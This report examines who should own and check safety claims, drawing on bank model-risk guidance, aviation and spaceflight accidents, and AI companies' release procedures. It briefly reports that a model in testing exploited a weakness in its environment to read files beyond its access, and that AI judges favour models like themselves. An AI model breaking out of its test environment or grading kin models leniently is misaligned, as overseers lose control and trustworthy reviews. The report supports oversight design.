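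The FDIC text also explains why the people who use a model are unreliable challengers. They concentrate on whatever affects their own results and are less likely to question an error that works in their favour. For example, research staff would soon complain if Model M's network block stopped a useful download, but they would have less reason to report that the block let everything through.

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026, as law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) recounts. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but describes the conditions slightly differently. Challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The quality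 of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure".

The new guidance gives banks more discretion. Under the old guidance, a bank was expected to review every model at least once a year and to forbid or tightly restrict the use of any model with significant deficiencies. The new guidance lets the timing vary and allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, with limits or closer monitoring. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

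The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. An AI company can use the effective-challenge test, but it cannot cite the bank guidance as an existing standard for reviewing a model like Model M.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. The level depends largely on how much the auditors see and how much they have to take on trust.

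- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
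- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, organisational processes and risks. The methods and organisations to do this do not yet exist.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

To check the claim that Model M is unlikely to leak a confidential file, an AAL-1 auditor might test the network block in a copy of the system and read the logs the company supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the tools team and inspect the history of the approved list, where the code-sharing website would appear. At AAL-3, the auditor might trace every route out of the company's computers, including routes that no sub-claim mentions. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the logs are genuine and complete,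 and that the company is not running another copy of Model M elsewhere.

The IEC grades measure an assessor's organisational distance, whereas an AAL rises with what the auditors can verify. Even at SIL 4, which requires that distance, the assessor may look at only a sample of documents. A company therefore needs to report both the AAL and the auditor's independence, for example by stating that an audit reached AAL-2 and that the auditor earns half its income from the company.

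Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria and could change the scope when they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If secrecy required redactions in the public report, the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full version.

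The proposal also includes a non-profit body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. By the proposal's own standards, readers should know that some of its co-authors work at organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from greater demand for audits.

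### What AI companies use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives a narrower account based on practices its members use or have considered. The account covers tests and reviews of particular models and their safeguards, but not wider auditing or checks of legal compliance. The Forum holds that third parties complement a company's internal work without replacing it, and that they have three functions.

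Confirmation means checking the company's own assessment. A reviewer can repeat its tests, examine whether those tests measure what they are meant to, or check the whole argument from results to conclusion. In robustness work, outsiders choose their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means lending the company expertise or extra staff, for example to design a test in a specialised field.

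The choice between these matters a lot for Model M. Suppose an outside laboratory repeats the twenty projects with the same software and instructions. It will probably get twenty failures again, because its copy of the software also stops after six hours. Even if the laboratory is independent in authorship, reporting line and money, it is still using the company's method. A reviewer might notice the cut-off by examining the test design, or avoid it by designing new projects. Repeating a test can still expose mistakes in how the company ran or scored it, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating such repeats on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

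Each way of confirming a claim can miss certain errors. A reviewer who checks only the design of a test cannot see errors that arise when the test is run. One who reads the whole argument may catch faulty reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but relies on the company's description of the system, which may differ from the system in use.

Supplementation is useful, but it is not independent review. An outside biologist who designs the company's test for biological weapons has helped produce the evidence, so the company needs someone else to review it. A company that reports "third-party involvement" should therefore say which of the three functions the third party performed.

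The Forum and Brundage and colleagues agree that outsiders can find errors that insiders miss, but they differ most over control. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, given the model and its risks. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms and freedom for auditors to change the scope. The Forum's approach suits companies with limited staff time and few qualified assessors to choose from. But it lets the developer, which has the most to lose from a bad result, decide how closely assessors look.

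### When a second reviewer helps

A company may respond to doubts about its reviewer by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose that one reviewer misses a serious flaw with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

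To see why, suppose each reviewer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the chance of a double miss. If the misses are unrelated, this chance is *pq*. Any excess over *pq* is the covariance of the scores, which equals their correlation times their standard deviations, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

If each reviewer misses one flaw in five, *p* and *q* are both 0.2 and the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

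| Correlation *r* | Both miss the flaw | Second reviewer misses it, if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches four in five of all flaws, but only two in five of those the first reviewer missed, which are the reason for having a second.

Reviewers can share errors for several reasons. Two people who learned to test models in the same team may both check the scoring of Model M's projects carefully without thinking to look for a time limit. Colleagues at one employer tend to see the same documents and have the same reasons to want a launch. Friends may hesitate to contradict each other, or one may read the other's findings first and stop looking. In its 2026 guidance on banks' models, the Federal Reserve similarly notes that shared assumptions, data or methods can affect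 several models at once.

A company can lower the correlation by having the reviewers write down their findings before they talk, and by giving them different methods. One might read the raw test runs while the other designs new projects. Some correlation will usually remain, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see. The 0.5 is only an illustration. To estimate the real figure, the company could plant known flaws in a practice safety case and record which reviewers find each one.

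### AI models as reviewers

An AI model could read the logs of all 100,000 of Model M's tasks, which no human reviewer would do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise or analyse material too sensitive for a company to give auditors directly.

However, running many copies of one model is a poor substitute for different reviewers. Suppose that a model cannot detect one flaw in nine because of how its developer trained it, and that each copy independently misses one in ten of the others. Each copy then misses 20 percent of flaws, and the correlation between two copies' misses is 0.5. Two copies together miss 12 percent. A thousand copies still miss about 11 percent, because no copy can detect that one flaw in nine.

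Using models from different companies makes reviews only somewhat more independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If two models chose at random among the wrong answers to a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

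The 60 percent figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is different from *r*, the degree to which their failures coincide. The figure still matters for review, because two models that reach the same wrong conclusion appear to confirm it.

A second problem arises when models judge other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as capabilities grew. An AI reviewer that resembles Model M might therefore judge its work too generously. Both studies are more than a year old and neither tested models on safety cases, so a company should test its current AI reviewers with planted flaws, as it would human reviewers.

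The six parts of independence apply here too, mainly to the people who operate the AI reviewer. If the head of research chooses the model, writes its instructions and can rerun it until it approves the claim, they control both the method and what gets reported. Using a different model would not solve that. Someone outside the programme should set the instructions before seeing any result, and keep a record of every run.

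### What independence costs

The people who built Model M know the most about it. A reviewer who has never worked with such a system, does not know the company and has no stake in the AI industry may be independent and still find nothing. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, lists confirmation bias and reviewers' unfamiliarity with the design among the weaknesses of safety cases. The 61508 Association cautions that people working outside their experience often do not realise what they do not know.

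The formula gives a rough idea of how much knowledge is worth giving up for independence. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws, and the company can add an insider or an outsider. The insider also misses 20 percent, and the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, so together they miss 12 percent. The outsider misses half of all flaws, but those misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, so together they miss 10 percent. The outsider is therefore the better second reviewer, despite missing far more flaws alone.

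The outsider can easily lose that advantage. If they learn about Model M mostly from the people who built it, they may pick up the same assumptions. A correlation of only 0.25 raises the share of flaws left undetected to 15 percent, which is worse than with the insider. An outsider who misses 80 percent of flaws would leave 16 percent undetected even with no correlation.

Some experience from spaceflight supports using outside reviewers. NASA reports in its software handbook that its IV&V programme found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on them. It credits new tools, new methods of analysis and new perspectives. This is NASA's account of its own programme, and it does not compare the results with what the same money would have achieved if spent on more insiders.

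Reviewers can also gain knowledge during a review, but they need the builders' cooperation. The 61508 Association advises an assessor who meets a defensive reaction to consider being less critical and more understanding. That may be the only way to learn how a system works, but it could also lead the assessor to soften a finding so that people keep talking. A reviewer who can insist on seeing the records has less need to hold back criticism to keep getting information.

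Cooling-off periods involve a similar trade-off. A tester who left the company last month knows where the weak points are, but may have written some of the evidence and may still have shares or close friends there. A long wait reduces those ties, but knowledge of AI systems goes out of date quickly. A company could instead let the former tester openly explain the system to the reviewer as a witness, with no say in the conclusion. No single reviewer needs to know everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations subcontract or form consortia to cover the necessary fields.

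According to the FDIC text of the 2011 bank guidance, developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party critically reviews their work and does additional checks. For Model M, the process owner's team could rerun the twenty projects without the cut-off, since it knows the software best. The reviewer would read the complete runs, choose several projects to repeat with different tools, and add a few that the team had not seen.

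## What do accidents in flight show about where safety authority should sit?

The reviewer of Model M can report that twenty interrupted test runs prove very little, and the company can launch anyway. To prevent that, the system safety authority needs the power to hold the launch until the evidence improves.

Aviation and spaceflight have given safety authority to different parties. Official inquiries have examined how that authority failed in the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. These accidents killed 367 people. Because such inquiries follow disasters, they can show how a check failed but not how often the same arrangement had worked.

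### Columbia: a programme that set its own margins

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, NASA managers maintained that the foam strike raised no "safety-of-flight" issue. This safety claim was false, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth sixteen days after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

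The Space Shuttle Program, the part of NASA that flew the shuttles, owned the safety claim. Its manager was responsible for the shuttle's safety and had a safety staff of one. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the programme also controlled its own schedule, costs, technical requirements and waivers (permissions to fly without meeting a requirement). A manager under pressure to launch on time could therefore relax the standard the launch had to meet. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported.

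The programme's list of critical items contained 5,396 hazards. In 4,222 cases a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed for ten years. A waiver can be reasonable when engineers cannot redesign or replace a part, but when three-quarters of the most dangerous items have one, waivers have become the usual practice rather than the exception.

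NASA employed many people to check the programme. Safety offices at its centres supported each flight, and a headquarters office signed the certificate of flight readiness. But the programme bought its safety services from the centres, so it was paying the people meant to oversee it. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at different points in the process. He organised a pre-launch safety review for headquarters and also advised the programme manager on safety, so he had to assess his own work.

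The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had also reversed the burden of proof during the flight. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. They relied partly on software designed for objects 1/400 the size of the piece of foam that hit the wing. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent. They had little capacity to do their own analysis, and the programme almost always had more information in any argument.

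Past success made the managers overconfident. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and all 87 flights between the Challenger accident of 1986 and Columbia's last mission had ended safely. By the same calculation as for Model M's test projects, 87 successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of losing the shuttle as high as 3.4 percent per flight.

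The commission that investigated the Challenger accident recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout NASA. NASA set up an office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety work still depended on the programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation, and pressed for central funding. NASA had not introduced central funding by the time of Columbia's final flight.

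### NASA's technical authority

The board found a better arrangement in the US Navy. SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding, does not let programme managers adjust a safety requirement by themselves. They need approval from the organisation with final authority over technical requirements, and also from the one that verifies compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would, among other things:

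- maintain the technical standards and be the only body that could grant waivers from them;
- analyse hazards across the whole shuttle system;
- decide which events counted as anomalies;
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

Whoever decides what counts as an anomaly determines what anyone has to investigate. Two flights before Columbia's, foam broke off the same part of the tank and hit a rocket booster. The programme did not treat this as a warning, and nobody raised it at Columbia's readiness review.

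The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready for launch and faces no cost or schedule pressure. Launches under its process had a 2.9 percent probability of failure, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The difference is weak evidence for independent verification, because military and commercial launches may also differ in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

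NASA first created an Independent Technical Authority within the office of its Chief Engineer. A task group monitoring the shuttle's return to flight was satisfied that NASA had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to a status report published by SpaceRef. NASA later revised the scheme, and its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three authorities covering all space flight programmes: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. After an internal review, NASA (2018) kept this structure and its independent funding in a decision memo.

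Under the governance directive that NASA (2023) issued in December, the agency appoints and funds its technical authorities separately from programmes and projects. Their power comes from the Administrator, who heads the agency. For engineering and safety, it passes to the Associate Administrator, then to the Chief Engineer or the chief of safety, and then to the directors of NASA's centres, whose staff exercise it. For medical matters, it passes to the Chief Health and Medical Officer.

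NASA's engineering and safety authorities have their own funding, but they and the officials in charge of its programmes all report to the Associate Administrator, who is one level below the head of the agency. If the Associate Administrator badly wants a launch, the separation between the authorities and the programmes offers less protection.

The relevant technical authority must formally agree before anyone accepts a technical risk to safety or mission success. The programme manager must also formally accept the risk, as must the people who will take it when human safety is at stake. A programme that wants relief from a requirement normally has to ask the organisation that set it. Managers at the next level up hear of the request and can overrule the decision.

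NASA staff who strongly disagree with a decision can raise a Formal Dissent, called a Dissenting Opinion until 2020 (NASA, 2023). The dissenter asks for a record of the disagreement. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and their own positions, and present these together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal all the way to the Administrator, and a manager who overrules the dissent must explain why.

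This procedure would have given the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing a way to bypass the managers who refused. But a dissent must have a "clear and sound rationale", which is hard to provide when the complaint is that somebody has withheld the evidence.

The system did not prevent serious trouble with Starliner, a Boeing capsule whose thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. An investigation team appointed by NASA found that the agency had at times overridden technical concerns because it wanted two providers of crew transport, Aerospace America reported. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, conceded that advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds".

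Part of the trouble was that nobody formally declared a mishap during the flight. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that, in the view of the agency's outside safety panel, the lack of one left it unclear for too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to make decisions. As with the foam, safety authority is easy to avoid if it takes effect only when managers classify an event a certain way.

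The panel's annual report for 2025, which NASA announced in February 2026, also listed technical authority among the main challenges. The panel wants technical authorities to have assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. In Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, an open letter from 2025, some staff had already opposed any change to technical authority made for reasons other than safety and mission assurance.

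### Nimrod XV230: a safety case that its adviser had not read

Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. The contractor, BAE Systems, drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, according to the summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The project team was the customer and had to rely on the safety case, so it owned the claim that the aircraft was safe, even though the contractor did most of the writing.

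The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to review the accident, and he reported in October 2009. He found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, was both Open and Unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company nevertheless gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly.

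QinetiQ, the adviser, was supposed to catch this, but the review found that it had signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Its signature gave the project team false confidence. QinetiQ did not use the access it had, although it looked independent on an organisation chart because it was a separate company and had not written the case.

The project team could itself have read the reports more critically. The Haddon-Cave review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about thirty years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* says the exercise cost £400,000, and that a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the review thought should have been a "wake up call". Pressure for savings competed with safety, airworthiness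 had become a part-time duty, and the organisation had lost technical skills.

The Ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's statement on the Ministry's response. It agreed to create an independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer and a new structure of "duty holders", named individuals personally responsible for the safety of the flying they oversee. The reform therefore gave the outside regulator more power and made it clearer who owned safety within the operation.

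Haddon-Cave also wanted organisations to write their own safety arguments. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes his proposal to replace safety cases with "risk cases" that would be short, easy to understand and "home-grown". An organisation that has to write its own case cannot so easily buy one and file it. It may still ask a contractor for test results or specialist analysis, but its own staff have to know how the argument works and where it is weak.

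### Boeing 737 MAX: employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before the plane enters service, but the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Boeing employees called "authorized representatives" judged on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft complied with FAA rules, even though their employer needed the agency's approval.

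Boeing owned the claim that the 737 MAX was safe. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The US House transportation committee investigated what the FAA had known. DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, reported that Boeing officials told the FAA at least twice that the flight crew manual did not need to mention MCAS. The officials said MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions, but it activated within those conditions on both fatal flights.

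Boeing also did not disclose that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a flight simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler notes that Boeing was not required to share the result, which the committee saw as a strong argument for a disclosure requirement. Boeing also failed to disclose that an alert for disagreement between sensors did not work on about 80 percent of the 737 MAX fleet, although the alert was a standard feature of the certified design.

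The authorized representatives could have passed some of this information to the FAA. According to AirInsight, the committee found that they failed in several instances to share important information, and that some concerns were raised only inside Boeing.

The representatives had reasons to be careful. In an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which DeFazio and Larsen cite, 39 percent of the employees who replied felt under undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what might happen if they reported it. The survey measured perceptions, not how many safety findings changed because of pressure. But if nearly a third of employees fear the consequences of complaining, a small number of complaints should not reassure a company. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on such employees.

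The regulator's managers were another weak point. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) summarises the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The experts worked outside the company, had the necessary knowledge and had objected, but the managers had the power to act on the objection, and they sided with Boeing.

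In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires makers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each of the makers' employees who will act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. The act also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's arrangements. In February 2024 the panel reported that reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

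The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing but supervises the company more closely. It renewed Boeing's authority to certify on the agency's behalf for three years from June 2025. In 2019 it had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it gave some of this work back, with the FAA and Boeing issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's work with its own, which it could not do if it had delegated everything.

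### What a system safety authority has to hold

NASA, the Ministry of Defence and the FAA all had someone to check safety claims. To hold back an unsafe system, a checker also needs control over requirements, waivers and its own budget, and the authority to order a stop.

| Power | What went wrong without it | What it would mean for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The shuttle programme set its own margins | The programme cannot cut the number of test projects or shorten them |
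| Waivers | Thousands of exceptions built up, many of them unreviewed for a decade | Only the authority can approve a launch after twelve projects, and the exception expires |
| Budget | The programme paid for its own safety oversight | The board funds the authority, with enough computing power to repeat the tests |
| Right to stop | No independent body could halt a shuttle launch | The authority can hold the launch, and can cut off the model afterwards |

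The same authority should control both the requirements and the waivers. If it controls only the waivers, the programme can rewrite a requirement instead of asking for a waiver. If it controls only the requirements, the programme can waive them, and even good requirements may rarely apply.

A safety authority's budget has to pay for tests as well as salaries. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to test how well the shuttle's wing panels withstood an impact, as the board itself did after the accident. A safety authority that can only read the programme's analysis must either approve it or argue against people who know more.

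A year before the accident, a task force on the shuttle's future proposed formalising the right to stop. NASA, the contractor that operated the shuttle, and an independent safety function would each hold a "key" to the certificate of flight readiness, so any one of them could prevent a launch. The board did not think this was a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent function should be able to shut down launch preparations or intervene after launch. The power to intervene after launch is especially relevant to AI models, because a company may discover what a model can do only once many people are using it.

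None of these powers helps an authority that does not know there is a problem. The FAA could have refused to approve the 737 MAX, but it did not have the simulator result. The project must therefore also have a duty to disclose such results to the authority, and engineers must be able to contact the authority without going through their managers.

Under NASA's rules, the technical authority must agree that a risk is acceptable, and the programme manager must also accept it. The authority can block a launch but cannot order one, so it never has to defend a launch that it pushed for.

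### The case against a separate authority

A safety body outside the project can lose touch with the engineering. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which recommended a separate authority, also found that NASA's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. Moving them further away could have made this worse. By the time a distant office sees a design, changing it may be so expensive that the office can only approve it or cause a long delay.

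The Navy's reactor programme deals with this problem by giving responsibility for safety to the engineers who own the technical requirements, instead of leaving it to an oversight office. Key headquarters staff also rotate into field posts so that they stay familiar with operations and maintenance. At Kennedy Space Center, however, NASA had placed quality assurance staff within the department that prepared shuttles for flight, and the board worried that they would become too close to the work to judge it.

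A separate authority may also make the project team feel less responsible. An engineer who knows that someone else will check a design has less reason to check it thoroughly, and a manager may come to see approval as the goal. The Nimrod safety case involved a contractor, a project team and an adviser, each of whom could assume that another had done the difficult work. NASA tries to prevent this by stating that the technical authority does not reduce a programme manager's responsibility for safety. The requirement that managers formally accept each risk probably does more, because it leaves a record with their names on it.

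Extra checks also take time and add complexity. The Columbia board drew on normal accident theory, which holds that failures are inevitable in complex, high-risk systems, and warned that additional layers of protection can interact in unintended ways. NASA now wants to increase "decision velocity" and encourages experimental projects to take more technical risk. An authority that applied the strictest requirements to every project would soon receive more waiver requests than it could properly examine.

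These objections are stronger against a remote safety office than against independent control of requirements and waivers. Safety engineers can work with the project team every day while someone outside the project decides their pay, hears their objections and rules on waivers. Boeing's representatives worked close to the design, but Boeing employed them to certify its own aircraft.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

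A system safety authority needs requirements to enforce, and older industries have more of them. SUBSAFE's requirements are clear and achievable, and the Navy rarely waives them. The reactor programme records the reasoning behind every technical requirement. AI companies have no comparable set of accepted rules about what a model must or must not do. They write their own safety frameworks, and the dispute over the wording of Anthropic's threshold for AI research showed that even readers inside the company can disagree about what a requirement means. An authority in an AI company would have to help develop the requirements it enforces, and could become attached to them as a result.

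Failure data are scarce too. By 2003 the nuclear Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, this record implies with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,800 reactor-years. On the same assumptions, half a year without a catastrophe from a new AI model is compatible with as many as six catastrophes a year.

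The company can learn faster about small failures that show up in ordinary use. If Model M completes 100,000 tasks without leaking a file, the same calculation puts the leak rate below about three in 100,000 tasks, provided later tasks resemble the earlier ones and somebody would have noticed a leak. But the company learns little from this result about harms that arise only in unusual circumstances or after an engineer gives the model a new tool.

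The two fields also change at different speeds. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, long enough to see the consequences of earlier decisions. An AI company may replace its best model several times in a year, so its safety authority would have to judge a new system before learning much from the last one. NASA can also ask astronauts whether they accept a risk, but most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm will never hear about the decision.

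The shuttle is a closer comparison to AI than the submarine. It had flown only 113 times, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the accident happened partly because NASA had treated a vehicle still under development as operational. The board still thought an independent authority could work at NASA, even without anything like the Navy's record. It imagined how differently the flight might have gone if a manager had asked for proof that the foam had not harmed Columbia. An authority in an AI company can ask for equivalent proof before a launch. But where nobody has agreed on the requirements, it also has to say in advance how much evidence would be enough. Otherwise it may refuse every model, or gradually come to accept whatever evidence the project has.

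## Who owns and who checks safety claims inside AI companies?

AI companies write their own rules for how much evidence a safety claim needs. Their safety frameworks set out these rules and describe who applies them. Readers can use these documents to trace who made the safety claim behind a release decision, who tested it, and who could have blocked the release.

### How Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1

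In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. The company had to decide how much the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Its policy sets one threshold for a model that could significantly help a person with basic technical training make a known kind of weapon, and a higher one for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had reached the first threshold but not the second. The company held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5.

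Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1. Outside testers tried different versions of the model, and their findings contributed to the risk assessment and the launch decision. METR's results were consistent with the company's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

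Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves launches, but risk reports go through a longer procedure. Staff experts in the subject assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They must then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint some of the company's directors.

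The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two officials have made it. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the policy gives it no routine vote on a launch. However, the board and the Trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, for example by arguing that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway. GovAI, a research institute, describes this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. Approval from outside management matters most when the company considers the industry's risks too high but wants to proceed anyway.

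The Trust gained further powers in April 2026. It can now request an external review of any risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes with some regret in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 report. A review would have been reasonable, because in that report the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released.

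Anthropic's employees are another check. They can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and they do not have to go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can take a complaint about that officer to a board member. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance could read the full risk report. Now at least 200 employees receive it, and the rest of the staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some information relevant to the risks was too sensitive to share so widely. The change is a sensible security measure, but it also reduces the number of people who could notice that a redaction hides a problem.

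The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer clearly make the decisions, but it is less clear who owns the claim. Under the policy, experts draft it and the two officials approve it, while the company as a whole is responsible for keeping its practices in line with a published report.

### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. For the pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) asked this team for a written internal review and METR for an external one. Both teams could read the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and both commented on whether it should have removed them. The internal reviewers agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence. Anthropic published their review, although the people who wrote the report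 did not accept every criticism. In April 2026 Anthropic again gave the team, along with technical staff more broadly, the text it had redacted from its risk report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

The team is strongest on access among the six parts of independence. It can also object, because the policy sends internal comments on a risk report to the board and the Trust even if the chief executive disagrees with the comments, though they arrive after the decision.

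Authorship is less clear-cut, because although the team did not write the pilot report, both groups of reviewers went through several rounds of revision with its authors. This improves a report but also makes the reviewers partly responsible for the final text. Anthropic says the drafting and the reviews led to substantial changes in its account of how models might cause harm, and to changes in how it trains them. Bank regulators would count these changes as evidence of effective challenge, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the internal team and how much from METR.

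The team's greatest weakness is that it works for the same chief executive who approves the reports it criticises. The policy requires internal feedback but does not name the team, protect its budget or specify who appoints its head. A future chief executive could therefore ask a more agreeable group for comments and still comply. On the independence scale that carmakers use, the team might reach I2, which requires reviewers to come from a different team and have a different direct superior. It would have trouble meeting I3, which also requires independence from whoever can release the product.

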